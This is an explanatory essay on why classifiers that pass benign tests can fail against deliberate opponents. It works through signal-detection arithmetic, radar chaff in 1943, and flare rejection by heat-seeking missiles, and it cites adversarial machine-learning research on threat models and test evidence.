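# Decoys, disguises and discriminators: why a system that passes its tests can be fooled by a deliberate opponent

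## How a discriminator decides, and what changes when the target can choose its appearance

A discriminator, which machine-learning researchers call a classifier, is an automated system that sorts the objects it observes into classes. A missile-defence radar separates warheads from decoys, the seeker of a heat-seeking missile separates an aircraft from the flares it drops, and the filter on a chatbot separates permitted requests from forbidden ones. Engineers usually judge a discriminator by running it on objects whose true class they know and counting the mistakes. The count is a fair guide to later performance as long as the later objects resemble the ones in the test. In war, fraud and computer security, an opponent works to make them differ. Armies have faced this problem since at least 1943, when British bombers filled German radar screens with echoes from strips of foil, and engineers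 have met it again with most new kinds of sensor since.

### Features, thresholds and the two errors

A discriminator decides what an object is from measurements of it. Each measured quantity it uses is called a feature, such as a temperature, the strength of a radar echo, or the number of times a word occurs in an email. The builders also store reference data, which describe how each class should look. They get these data from earlier measurements, from calculation or, if the objects belong to a foreign army, from intelligence and some guessing.

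A decoy is an object that an opponent deploys so that the defender will mistake it for the real target. Suppose a discriminator measures a single feature. Readings from decoys follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and readings from real targets follow N(3,1). The discriminator calls everything above a threshold of 1.5 a target. It therefore mistakes 6.7% of decoys for targets, and each of these errors is a false alarm, which means the system has taken something harmless for a target. It also misses 6.7% of real targets because they read below 1.5.

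Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 2.33, only 1% of decoys raise a false alarm, but the discriminator misses 25% of the targets. The right balance depends on how serious each mistake is and how many targets and decoys appear. With ten targets among a thousand decoys, a threshold of 1.5 finds about nine targets but also flags 67 decoys. The modern theory rests on Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), which compares balancing the two errors to a court weighing the conviction of an innocent man against the acquittal of a guilty one. Neyman and Pearson held that mathematics could be used to control the two risks but not to decide how to balance them.

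They proved which rule gives the fewest misses for a given rate of false alarms. A reading's likelihood ratio is its probability (strictly, its probability density) under the target distribution divided by its probability under the decoy distribution. The best rule declares a target whenever this ratio exceeds some constant. The proof is an exchange argument that compares this rule with any other that has the same false-alarm rate. The two rules disagree on two sets of readings: those that only the ratio rule calls targets, and those that only the other rule does. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, both sets have the same probability under the decoy distribution. Every reading in the first set has a ratio above the constant, and every reading in the second has a ratio at or below it, so the first set is at least as probable under the target distribution. The other rule therefore detects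 no more targets than the ratio rule.

In the example, the likelihood ratio at a reading x is exp(3x − 4.5), which rises with x and equals 1 at x = 1.5. A plain threshold is therefore the best possible rule based on that reading alone.

Neyman and Pearson stated that their proof requires both distributions to be fully specified in advance. They also showed that if the alternative to N(0,1) might have its mean on either side of zero, no single rule is best against all the possibilities. They were thinking of a scientist who doesn't know the true mean. The defender is worse off against an opponent who can set the mean, because the opponent does so after thinking about the rule.

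### What the opponent can do to the example

A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make the discriminator err. The simplest one here is to build decoys that better resemble the targets, which engineers call simulation. If the opponent gives his decoys the targets' mean of 3, 93.3% of them read above the threshold. He can also leave the decoys as they are and disguise the targets by lowering their mean to 0, which is called anti-simulation. The discriminator then misses 93.3% of the targets.

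| Opponent's choice | Mean of decoys | Mean of targets | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Simulation | 3 | 3 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Anti-simulation | 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| One broad spread for both classes | −5 to 8 | −5 to 8 | 50% | 50% |

An opponent who swapped the two means would push both error rates to 93.3%, but only until the defender noticed and reversed the rule. The strategy in the last row of the table is more durable. The opponent draws the mean of every object, target or decoy, uniformly from the range between −5 and 8. Readings from the two classes then follow the same distribution, so the likelihood ratio is 1 at every reading and any threshold flags the same share of decoys as of targets. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate by exactly as much as it raises the miss rate, and the two rates always sum to 100%, as they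 would with random guessing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000), a technical study critical of the national missile defence that the United States was then planning, describes the same choices for warheads. A country can build replicas of the warhead, make its decoys differ slightly from one another so that the warhead doesn't stand out, or disguise the warhead itself. If it disguises the warhead, the decoys only have to resemble the disguise, not a bare warhead. Disguise also defeats a common shortcut called bulk filtering, in which the defence quickly discards every object that matches its reference data poorly, because a disguised warhead matches poorly and may be discarded first.

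Knowing about the trick does not always help the defender. According to the same study, the United States left some of its 1960s countermeasures at a lower classification because designers thought them "spy-proof", meaning that the Soviet Union could have learned everything about them and still been unable to counter them. The broad spread in the table is similar, because the defender can know the exact range from which the opponent draws and be no better off.

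Suppose the defender had already tested the discriminator on 1,000 decoys and 1,000 targets from the original distributions. This is a benign test, meaning that nobody designed the objects to defeat the system. He would expect about 67 errors in each class, and two standard errors would be 1.6 percentage points, so the test would estimate the 6.7% fairly precisely. With a million objects in each class, two standard errors would be 0.05 points. Neither test gives any information about the 93.3%, because both sample the original distributions and not the one the opponent would create by altering his objects. The result of each test has the same probability whether or not the opponent can alter his objects, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1.

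The Union of Concerned Scientists study distinguished effectiveness, a property of the system, from confidence, which is how well testing has established that property. The planned American system reportedly had a design requirement of 95% effectiveness with 95% confidence. The study argued that even a long run of successful tests is weak evidence of effectiveness in a real attack if the tests do not approximate the conditions of one. Although the study was advocating a position, this part of its argument is arithmetic and does not depend on any view about missile defence.

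### Drift and deception

Objects in service often differ from objects in a test without anybody intending it. Sensors age, seasons change, and customers start writing about new things. Statisticians call this distribution shift. If an ageing sensor reads half a unit low on everything, misses in the example rise from 6.7% to 15.9%, while false alarms fall to 2.3%. The routine remedy is to collect fresh readings and move the threshold down to 1.0, which returns both rates to 6.7% and does not affect how the sensor ages.

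An opponent adapts to the classifier. In *Adversarial Classification*, a study of spam filters, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) noted that learning methods for drifting data allow the source of the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. Early, simple statistical filters worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When engineers taught the filters to spot these tricks, spammers found others.

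A deliberate change also has far more effect than an accidental one of the same size, and the gap widens as the number of measurements grows. Suppose the single reading in the example is a score combining a hundred independent measurements, each with the same noise. A disturbance of total size 3 in a random direction among those hundred moves the score by about 0.3 on average (root mean square), because most of it changes combinations of measurements that don't affect the score. If it lowers the targets' score by that amount, misses rise to about 11.5%. An opponent who knows how the score weights the measurements can direct all 3 units toward lowering it, which raises misses to 93.3%. Small, deliberately chosen changes to images work the same way.

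A system's robustness to weather, wear and odd lighting, even when thoroughly tested, is weak evidence that it will resist deception. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise against it. They add that failures caused by deception may not show up in the error rate on held-out data, the part of the original collection that engineers set aside for testing.

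### Who moves first, and what he knows

A claim that a system is secure against an opponent has to specify the opponent. The threat model does this by stating what he knows, what he can change and what resources he has. Gilmer and colleagues also include his goal, which may be to cause one particular error or any error. Their examples show how much opponents differ. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past an automated copyright detector can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers will tolerate the changes. But someone hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement has to keep the people in the room from noticing. A defence against changes that people can't notice would therefore be of little use against the boxing stream.

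A threat model should also include an opponent who bypasses the discriminator. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists manoeuvring warheads and attacks on the defence's own installations among the countermeasures. Getting better at telling warheads from decoys would not counter either of these.

The error rates also depend on who moves first. In the same example, suppose the opponent can lower his targets' mean by at most 2, from 3 to 1. If he has to do this before the defender sets the threshold, the defender sets it at 0.5, halfway between the two means, and holds each error rate to 30.9%. If the defender has already committed to 1.5, he misses 69.1% of the targets. If he foresees the disguise and commits to 0.5 in advance, the opponent can leave the targets alone and raise the decoys' mean by 2 instead, and 93.3% of the decoys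 then pass for targets.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that moving last helps the opponent because it limits the data the defender can collect. If the opponent moves first, any procedure he follows defines a distribution of objects that the defender can sample and train on. But if his procedure depends on the finished discriminator, the defender has no fixed distribution to sample.

Missile defence is one of the less favourable cases for the defender. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the large radars take years to build in plain view, so an attacker can choose countermeasures after learning the general design. The defence might watch the attacker's flight tests, but the attacker knows this and can stage misleading ones. The attack would be over within hours or at most days, which leaves no time to learn from the first failures. Spam filtering is easier because the daily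 losses are small and engineers can respond to them every day. A counter-countermeasure, which is a change to the discriminator meant to defeat a known countermeasure, is much more useful to a defender who will face another attack.

Guarding against a move the opponent might make causes the defender to miss more targets, even if the opponent never makes it. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) lets the defender use any rule that keeps false alarms under a fixed cap, while the opponent picks the distribution of the hostile objects from a permitted set. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) lets the opponent alter the harmless class as well, as he does when he combines simulation with anti-simulation. The cap must then hold against every alteration he could make. Suppose that he can raise the decoys' mean by up to 1 and that the cap is 6.7%. The threshold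 has to rise to 2.5, and the discriminator now misses 30.9% of undisguised targets, even if the opponent leaves every decoy unaltered.

How much the opponent knows is the most disputed part of any threat model. The American standards body NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, he has little or none and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. NIST treats an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence, as a form of white-box attack.

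Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all of the other's parameters, while conceding that this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer the classifier. Their objection is fair, but an opponent who can test the classifier can often learn what he needs in a few tries. If he can set the reading precisely and see the verdict each time, he can halve a range of 10 units ten times and locate the threshold to within a hundredth of a unit. A country with five missiles and no access to another country's radar can't do that. Assuming full knowledge is still the cautious choice for a test. NIST gives the same reason for studying white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge, because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

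### Features that are costly to fake

A discriminator can still work against a deliberate opponent. The opponent in the table wins because he can change the mean without penalty, whereas Dalvi and colleagues attached a penalty to every change. In their model, each feature adds to or subtracts from a score, the logarithm of the odds that an object is hostile. The opponent looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score under the threshold, and he leaves the object alone if that penalty is greater than what a successful deception is worth to him. They remark that a spammer will not rewrite his message so far that it stops selling the product. In the running example, a target that reads 3 has a log likelihood ratio of 4.5, and each unit of reading is worth 3, so the opponent must shift the reading by 1.5 units. If the penalty for that shift is greater than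 what a miss is worth to him, the discriminator goes on working, even if he knows everything about it.

*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) defines a security margin, the largest average distortion per measurement at which a defender can still tell two sources apart with error rates that shrink exponentially as measurements accumulate. If the opponent in the example can only shift his targets, the margin is 3 units. At a shift of 2, a single reading gives error rates of 30.9%. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces them to 0.6%, provided that the spread comes from sensor noise and not from real differences between objects. At a shift of 3, the curves coincide and no number of readings helps. An opponent who can alter both classes can make the curves coincide by shifting each class only 1.5 units.

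How hard a feature is to fake can matter more than how well it separates the classes in a test. Add a second, independent feature to the example, again N(0,1) for decoys and N(3,1) for targets, and suppose that the opponent can easily fake the first feature but cannot fake the second. The best rule on benign data adds the two readings and declares a target when the sum exceeds 3. Its error rates are 1.7%, compared with 6.7% for a rule that uses only the second feature. Now suppose the opponent gives the decoys the targets' mean on the first feature. The adding rule, which a defender would have chosen after a benign test, then raises a false alarm on half of all decoys, while the rule that uses only the second feature stays at 6.7%.

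Weight is the standard example of a property that is hard to fake. A missile can carry only so much, and a decoy as heavy as a warhead takes the place of one. The Pentagon used this argument in its answer to critics in 2000. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000) summarised the reply as saying that a decoy can copy some aspects of a warhead, such as its heat or radar reflection, but not all of them unless it has the size and weight of the real thing. This argument is sound for simulation, but it doesn't address anti-simulation, where the opponent changes the warhead and no longer needs a decoy that matches a bare one. The defender has to consider both how hard it is to give a decoy the target's value for a property and how hard it is to give the target a decoy's value.

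The defender also has to be able to measure the hard-to-fake feature in time. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so their motion doesn't reveal their weight until they reach the atmosphere, where drag slows the balloon more. The interceptors the United States planned in 2000 could not work that low, because heating would blind their infrared sensors and their airframes would become unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists added that for targets far from the launch site, the defence would have to fire before the slowing began. It also said that an attacker could mix in somewhat heavier decoys, which drag would reveal even later.

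## Foil strips against German radar, 1943 to 1945

On the night of 24/25 July 1943, British bomber crews on their way to Hamburg dropped millions of strips of metallised paper, now called chaff. The British called it Window and the Germans called it Düppel. Drag left the strips hanging in the air while the bombers flew on, but German radars had no equipment that could use this difference in speed to tell the strips from the bombers.

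### How the Würzburg followed an aircraft

The Würzburg radar aimed German anti-aircraft guns, and a larger version guided night fighters. In *The Radar War*, Hepcke, who examined captured Allied radars at a German aeronautical research institute during the war, gives the smaller radar's wavelength as 54 cm, its dish diameter as 3 m and its range against aircraft as 30 km. The radar sent out short pulses of radio waves and timed the echoes. An echo from an aircraft 30 km away returned after 200 microseconds, the time radio waves take to travel the 60 km there and back. To find the aircraft's direction, the radar rotated a small antenna slightly off-centre in front of the dish, so that the beam swept out a narrow cone. If the aircraft was off the cone's axis, the echo grew stronger and weaker with each turn, and the operator moved the dish until the echo held steady.

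The radar measured the range, direction and strength of an echo. None of these measurements could distinguish an aircraft from anything else that reflected radio waves, but this hardly mattered at first because little else was in the night sky at 5,000 metres.

British engineers later tested a captured set, and Bauer's *Deckname Würzburg* reproduces their conclusions of June 1944. They found the set fairly easy to operate, even for people with little training, and following a target's range was particularly simple as long as its echo stood well above the noise. Among foil, an aircraft's echo no longer stood out, because the beam was roughly 10 degrees wide. At 20 km it covered a patch of sky about 3.5 km across, and echoes from everything in that patch at the same range ran together.

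### How many strips equal a bomber

Engineers express the strength of an echo as a cross-section, the area that would give the same echo if it scattered all the radar power hitting it evenly in every direction. A strip half a wavelength long, 27 cm for the Würzburg, resonates. The incoming wave drives a current back and forth along the strip, and the current radiates as it would in a transmitting antenna. In antenna theory, the cross-section of such a strip seen side-on is G²λ²/π, where λ is the wavelength and G is 1.64, the factor by which the strip concentrates power in its best direction. This gives 0.86λ², or 0.25 square metres at the Würzburg's wavelength of 54 cm. The strips were 2 cm wide, so the cross-section is about 46 times the area of the strip itself.

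Most strips in a cloud are not side-on to the radar. Averaged over random orientations, a strip's radar cross-section is about 0.15λ², or 0.044 square metres. An aircraft's cross-section varies widely with the angle of view, but if 50 square metres is a fair figure for a heavy bomber, about 1,100 strips equal one bomber. If the figure is 100 square metres, it takes about 2,300.

The Hamburg figures are consistent with this. Hepcke says that the bombers dropped 92 million strips, about 116,000 for each aircraft sent. Crews had orders to drop one bundle a minute for roughly an hour, so each bundle must have held about 2,000 strips. Each crew was therefore adding roughly one bomber's worth of false echo to the German screens every minute.

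### A secret that both sides kept

The British Chiefs of Staff approved the use of Window in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that foil would also interfere with the radar carried by Britain's own night fighters, and the Chiefs withdrew permission. In October an intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle, but Fighter Command still feared that German bombers would copy the tactic. The delay lasted about sixteen months.

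By July 1943, British fear of German foil was out of proportion to the size of the German bomber force. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated from both sides' losses between April and mid-July that foil would have saved 230 British bombers and their crews, and 16 German ones. The minister responsible for civil defence was still objecting on 15 July, and Churchill himself took responsibility for the decision to use foil. The Germans dropped foil over England from October 1943, but they had too few bombers to gain much from it.

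The British used part of the delay to study German radar. In December 1942 a Wellington bomber carrying listening equipment left the main force near Frankfurt and posed as a straggler. A night fighter attacked it and wounded four of the crew, but the wireless operator sent home the details of the fighter's Lichtenstein radar. According to *The Bomber War*, part of the Canadian official history, the Lichtenstein worked in the same frequency range as the Würzburg. Foil cut to a single length would therefore work against the radars used by the guns, the ground controllers and the fighters.

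German engineers had the same idea at about the same time and were just as worried about it. *Düppel considerations* summarises a wartime German timetable. Its earliest warning that foil could jam radar is dated August 1941, although the year may be a typing error. In October 1942 a section of the air ministry called for immediate action. In December a senior official received orders to start work on a remedy, and in January 1943 the test station at Werneuchen recommended investigating a method based on the Doppler effect. The next entry is the Hamburg raid. The engineers first demonstrated the remedy on 10 August, seventeen days later.

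Official secrecy probably accounts for part of this delay, since *Düppel considerations* describes a complete ban on mentioning the subject. Radar crews can't practise against a trick they aren't allowed to hear about, and engineers will struggle to get men and factory space for a remedy whose purpose they can't explain. The ban didn't keep the method from the British, who already had it.

### Hamburg

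Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg on the first night, and twelve, or 1.5%, failed to return. British listeners heard German controllers and pilots sounding confused over the radio, and crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. The raid killed about 1,500 people, and attacks over the following week brought the death toll to roughly 40,000. Hepcke gives British losses on the first night as only three aircraft, which British records contradict, so his other numbers may also be unreliable.

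During the Battle of the Ruhr, the bombing campaign from March to July 1943, the loss rate on major raids had been 4.7%. The Canadian history gives 5.4% for June alone. At those rates, the British would have lost 37 to 43 aircraft over Hamburg.

Foil may not explain the whole difference. The bombers came in over the sea from the north-west and spent less time above defended country than on many raids. According to Hepcke, the British also used new transmitters that night to jam the Freya, a long-range warning radar whose 2.4 m wavelength the 27 cm strips didn't match. Losses also varied widely from raid to raid. The British lost 3.2% of the force that attacked Essen in March without foil, while *103 Squadron RAF*, a squadron history, gives a loss of 3.7% for the attack on the same city with foil the night after Hamburg.

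In the 33 major raids on Germany between 24 July and mid-November, Bomber Command flew about 17,000 sorties and lost 4.1% of them, against 4.7% in the Ruhr campaign. The share of aircraft that returned damaged fell further, from 11.5% to 6.6%. Many of the later targets had fewer guns around them, which would lower both figures, but the flights were also longer and gave night fighters more time to attack. Casualties rose over the same period among the light Mosquito bombers, which are a rough control group because they flew singly or in small numbers and had no cloud of foil to hide in.

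### Speed as a feature

A German radar station on Heligoland, an island on the bombers' route, noticed the weakness of foil on the first night. History Learning Site quotes its complaint about "so many point-targets looking like aircraft, either stationary or slow moving". The site also says the station reported 11,000 bombers, but that figure looks more like a later calculation than a count. About 745 aircraft carried on to the target, each dropping a bundle a minute, and the site says a cloud stayed effective for fifteen minutes. Multiplying these figures gives 11,175.

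Foil loses its forward speed almost as soon as it leaves the aircraft and then drifts with the wind, whereas a bomber must keep its speed to stay in the air. The Doppler effect shifts the frequency of a radar echo by twice the object's speed towards or away from the radar, divided by the wavelength. At a wavelength of 54 cm, a bomber approaching at 100 metres per second shifts the echo by 370 Hz, while foil blown towards the radar at 10 metres per second shifts it by 37 Hz.

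The standard Würzburg couldn't measure the shift because its transmitter started each pulse at a random point in the wave, which left nothing steady to compare the echoes with. An add-on called Würzlaus ("Würzburg louse") made every pulse start at the same point. When an aircraft moves a quarter of a wavelength (13.5 cm) closer, the echo's path shortens by half a wavelength, so its crests arrive where troughs were before. An aircraft approaching at 100 metres per second covers that distance in just over a thousandth of a second, while foil drifting towards the radar at 1 metre per second takes a hundred times as long. Hepcke explains that the foil appeared on the screen as a slightly wavy bump, while the aircraft's echo jumped with every pulse and blurred into something like a washed-out louse.

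Engineers demonstrated a second add-on, Nürnberg, in September 1943. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* describes how it turned the echo into sound so that an operator could listen for the flutter of propeller blades, which was absent from foil echoes.

Hepcke dates the first deliveries of Würzlaus to mid-September, seven weeks after Hamburg, and estimates that the British would have needed three times as much foil against it to hide the bombers equally well. Crews would have had to drop three bundles a minute instead of one, which was a nuisance but feasible. Telefunken, the radar's manufacturer, developed a better device that subtracted a delayed copy of the signal from the signal, so that everything unchanged cancelled out. It was not tested until the summer of 1944, and Hepcke's account suggests that it saw little or no service. The Allies could also bypass the Doppler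 devices with the American Carpet II transmitter, which searched for a Würzburg's frequency and covered it with noise. Hepcke says the Allies had 24,000 of these transmitters.

Foil is hard to pass off as a bomber by speed, since a strip would need propulsion to keep up with one. Making a bomber look as slow as foil is easier, because the Doppler effect only registers movement along the line to the radar. One of the German add-ons accepted echoes shifted by between 200 and 700 Hz, which at this wavelength corresponds to speeds of 54 to 189 metres per second along that line. A bomber flying at 100 metres per second drops below the lower limit once its course is more than 57 degrees away from the line to the radar. If courses were random, 36% of them would fall in that blind sector. Modern pilots deliberately turn across the beam for this reason, though a second radar elsewhere will usually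 have a better angle.

An aircraft can now direct a radio signal at its own chaff, with the frequency altered so that the reflection has the Doppler shift of an aircraft. Using Doppler shift to tell chaff from aircraft also depends on drag slowing the chaff, so the method is much less useful against chaff and balloons in space.

### Fighters that did without radar control

The quicker German answer was to stop relying on the Würzburg. Major Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had been arguing for single-engined day fighters that would hunt freely over the target, where searchlights and fires lit the bombers from below. He tried this method, called Wilde Sau (Wild Boar), over Cologne on 3/4 July 1943, three weeks before Hamburg, so he can't have designed it as a reply to foil. After Hamburg, the German air force expanded his small unit into three fighter wings, and radar-equipped night fighters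 joined in.

The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator on a night over Berlin in August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." His crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time, and his pilot shot down two. In the second Berlin raid of that series, German aircraft dropped parachute flares from above so that fighters could see the bombers without radar.

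British losses were soon back above their level before Hamburg:

| Raid on Berlin | Foil | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 27/28 March 1943 | No | 2.3% |
| 29/30 March 1943 | No | 6.4% |
| 23/24 August 1943 | Yes | about 8% |
| 31 August 1943 | Yes | 7.6% |
| 3/4 September 1943 | Yes | 6.3% |

The last raid looks better partly because Bomber Command had left out its most vulnerable aircraft. On 31 August it had lost 16% of the Stirlings, an older type. Foil still protected bombers that stayed inside the cloud, and according to the Canadian history, stragglers outside it suffered most. But the cloud also revealed where the formation was. Ground controllers who could no longer follow a single aircraft could still see where the foil was thickest, and they directed fighters there by radio to search by eye.

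Wilde Sau depended on good weather and on pilots who could land a day fighter in the dark. Accidents and icing in the autumn wore the units down, and the Luftwaffe ended the experiment in the spring of 1944.

### A longer wavelength, and longer strips

By then night fighters were receiving a new radar, the Lichtenstein SN-2, with a wavelength of about 3.3 m. A 27 cm strip is a twelfth of that wavelength, so it doesn't resonate. By a rough calculation, its echo is thousands of times weaker than at a wavelength of 54 cm, so even large quantities of the old foil had little effect on the SN-2.

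The SN-2 was no better than the older Lichtenstein at telling foil from aircraft, but it worked at a wavelength for which the British had not yet cut any foil. That advantage would last only until they learned the wavelength. Würzlaus relied instead on the difference in speed between foil and aircraft, which remained even after the British knew how Würzlaus worked.

On 13 July 1944 a German night fighter landed by mistake at Woodbridge, an airfield in eastern England, with its SN-2 radar intact. Within weeks British bombers were dropping strips long enough to resonate with it. The SN-2's longer wavelength now helped the British, because the cross-section of a resonant strip grows with the square of the wavelength. A strip 1.65 m long returns about 37 times the echo that a 27 cm strip returns to a Würzburg, although it is only six times as long. If a bomber's own cross-section is about the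 same at both wavelengths, 30 to 60 long strips return the same echo as one bomber, and the British needed about a sixth of the length of foil that they needed against a Würzburg.

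## Heat-seeking missiles tested against their own side's flares

Pilots drop flares, small cartridges that burn much hotter than a jet engine, to draw away missiles that steer by heat. Missile designers have responded by building seekers, the part of the missile that finds and follows the target, that reject flares. Engineers need flares to test such a seeker, and the easiest ones to get are their own air force's. According to John Manclark, who commanded the American unit that flew Soviet-built fighters, the United States ended up in the 1980s with a missile that ignored American flares and followed Soviet ones.

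### How a spinning disc finds an aircraft

The American Sidewinder, which Taiwanese pilots first used in combat in September 1958, became the model for most later heat-seeking missiles. Early seekers had a single infrared detector, which could measure how much heat arrived but not where it came from. A spinning disc supplied the direction, as White (2012) explains in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy textbook.

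A telescope in the missile's nose focused the scene onto the disc in front of the detector. One half of the disc had alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half let through 50% of the radiation evenly. The signal from an aircraft flickered while the spokes passed over its image and was steady under the plain half. A disc with five spokes, spinning 100 times a second, produced one burst of 1,000-hertz flicker per turn. The timing of the burst within the turn showed which way the aircraft lay from the centre, and the missile swung its telescope until the aircraft was centred again.

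The spokes also helped to separate aircraft from sunlit clouds. The image of a distant aircraft was about as wide as one spoke, so each opaque spoke blocked it completely, whereas a cloud covered several spokes and flickered only weakly. This rule works on clouds because nobody designs them to fool a missile, but a flare also makes a small image, so the spokes don't filter it out.

When a flare and an aircraft are both in view, a seeker of this kind follows a point between them, weighted by brightness. If the flare is four times as bright, the point lies four-fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the telescope follows this point and the aircraft slides out of view. Most heat-seeking missiles can't search for a target again after launch, so the flare only has to keep burning until the aircraft is out of view.

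A common US Navy flare fits in a tube 15 cm long and less than 4 cm wide. A flare that small can outshine an engine only by being much hotter, and the usual mixture of magnesium and Teflon produces carbon particles that glow at thousands of degrees. *Review of Expendable Infrared Countermeasures* (Koch, 2010) gives an aircraft's average infrared temperature as about 700 K, or 427 °C. By Planck's law, the standard formula for heat radiation, a surface at 2,000 °C emits about 780 times as much per square centimetre as one at 427 °C between 1.8 and 2.5 micrometres, the band early seekers used. Between 3.5 and 4.8 micrometres, it emits only about 42 times as much. Later missiles used longer wavelengths, which also let them detect an aircraft from the front, and flares had more trouble outshining the target.

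### Four rules for rejecting flares

Designers also looked for features that distinguish flares from aircraft. Four are widely known, and each relies on a trait that ordinary flares had.

A flare has to become bright while it is still close to the aircraft, or it will leave the seeker's view before it can pull the telescope away. It therefore reaches full strength almost at once, and a seeker can treat a sudden jump in brightness as a sign of a flare. White says that missiles can use this sign to trigger other tests, but considers it too weak to use alone. One likely reason is that an aircraft also brightens suddenly when its pilot lights the afterburner. A flare that brightens slowly avoids the jump, but it works best at long range, where it stays in view with the aircraft for longer. At short range it may leave the seeker's view before it is bright enough.

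A "two-colour" seeker compares the heat in two infrared bands. Koch reports that aircraft typically give off 7 to 10 times as much heat in the longer of the two bands above as in the shorter. For a flare at 2,000 °C, Planck's law gives a ratio of about 0.36, which is 20 to 30 times lower. The difference is large enough to tolerate considerable measurement error, but it depends on the flare being much hotter than an aircraft. Newer flares use pyrophoric materials, which burn on contact with air and can match an aircraft's ratio more closely. These flares are usually dimmer, and because they need oxygen from the air, their brightness varies with altitude and speed. A flare as cool as an aircraft also loses the 780-fold advantage, so it needs about as much glowing surface as the aircraft has. One way to provide that surface is to pack the flare with thin metal foils that spread out as they burn.

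Motion offers a third clue, as it did with foil. An ordinary flare has no engine, so it slows sharply and falls away while the aircraft flies on. Armada International's *Airborne Deception*, a trade-press article, describes seekers that distinguish flares from aircraft by their rate of motion as well as their spectrum. If a flare has dropped 25 metres behind the aircraft, a seeker 2 km to the side sees the two 0.7 degrees apart, with the gap growing quickly. From directly behind, those 25 metres lie along the line of sight and produce no angle, so the seeker has to rely on the flare's fall. This method depends on flares being unpowered, and manufacturers have defeated it with "kinematic" flares, which have their own thrust or a shape that keeps them moving with the aircraft for a while.

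The newest seekers replace the disc and single detector with a grid of detectors that forms an image. In the image, an aircraft appears as an extended shape with hot and cool parts, while a flare appears as a compact bright spot. This difference is less useful at long range. If a grid has 128 detectors across a view 3 degrees wide, a 15-metre aircraft seen from the side covers about 37 of them at 1 km but fewer than four at 10 km, too few to show much of a shape. At closer range, an opponent can fill the image with many hot spots, dazzle the detectors with a flash, or spread burning material over an area as large as an aircraft.

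A flare that gets past one of these rules may not get past another. A slow-burning magnesium flare, for instance, still has the wrong ratio between the two bands. Crews also rarely know which type of missile is approaching. White therefore recommends releasing several kinds of flare together and in sequence. He says engineers can always design a decoy to defeat a missile if they know how it works, but have a harder time with one they have never examined. Missile designers have the same difficulty with unfamiliar flares.

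### The AIM-9P and the flares from Afghanistan

Manclark commanded the US Air Force's 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron from 1985 to 1987. Under a secret programme called Constant Peg, the squadron flew Soviet-built fighters over Nevada so that American pilots could practise against them. In 2012 he told Bill Sweetman, a reporter at *Aviation Week*, about a test of the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares. The National Interest's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) reprinted the story at length.

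According to Manclark, the CIA gave the squadron a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and the maintenance crew had it working on a MiG-21 four hours later. In the 1987 test, the AIM-9P ignored American flares and went straight for the aircraft, but it followed Soviet flares when the MiG released them. Manclark said engineers had designed the missile to reject American flares. He said the Soviet flares "were dirty, and none of them looked the same", and that they differed from American ones in burn time, intensity and separation.

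The claim rests on one witness, Manclark. Eric Palmer Blog's *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012) repeats his words about the flares, but only by quoting Sweetman's report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg* independently confirms Manclark's position and that he gave a public talk about the programme, but it doesn't mention flares. He was well placed to know the result, and he later became the Air Force's director of test and evaluation. But he was speaking 25 years after the event, and in the published quotations he gave no number of trials or success rate and didn't say whether the squadron fired missiles or only watched how their seekers responded. His account is good evidence that such a failure happened, but not of how often the AIM-9P would have failed in combat.

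The mechanism he described is plausible, and the flares' irregularity alone could explain much of the seeker's failure. Suppose a seeker takes a single reading of each object and accepts anything above 3 as an aircraft. If American flares give readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about one in 740 will fool the seeker. Suppose Soviet flares have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, because they are made less consistently. About 16% of them will fool it. If a pilot releases ten, the chance that at least one does so is 82%, against 1.3% for ten American flares. Engineers who compared only the averages would find no difference between the two kinds.

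Soviet engineers didn't need to know anything about the AIM-9P to make flares that fooled it, because a flare from a different factory was enough. Manclark didn't claim that they had designed their flares against this missile, though they may have had American missiles in mind. The United States began supplying Afghan fighters with the shoulder-fired Stinger in 1986 and, according to White, the losses sped up Soviet work on flares. An opponent who had examined the AIM-9P could presumably have made a more effective flare.

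Manclark said the unit had the same trouble with simulators of Soviet surface-to-air missiles. Whenever the Americans obtained the real weapon, it differed from the simulator they had built.

### Substitutes for the opponent's hardware

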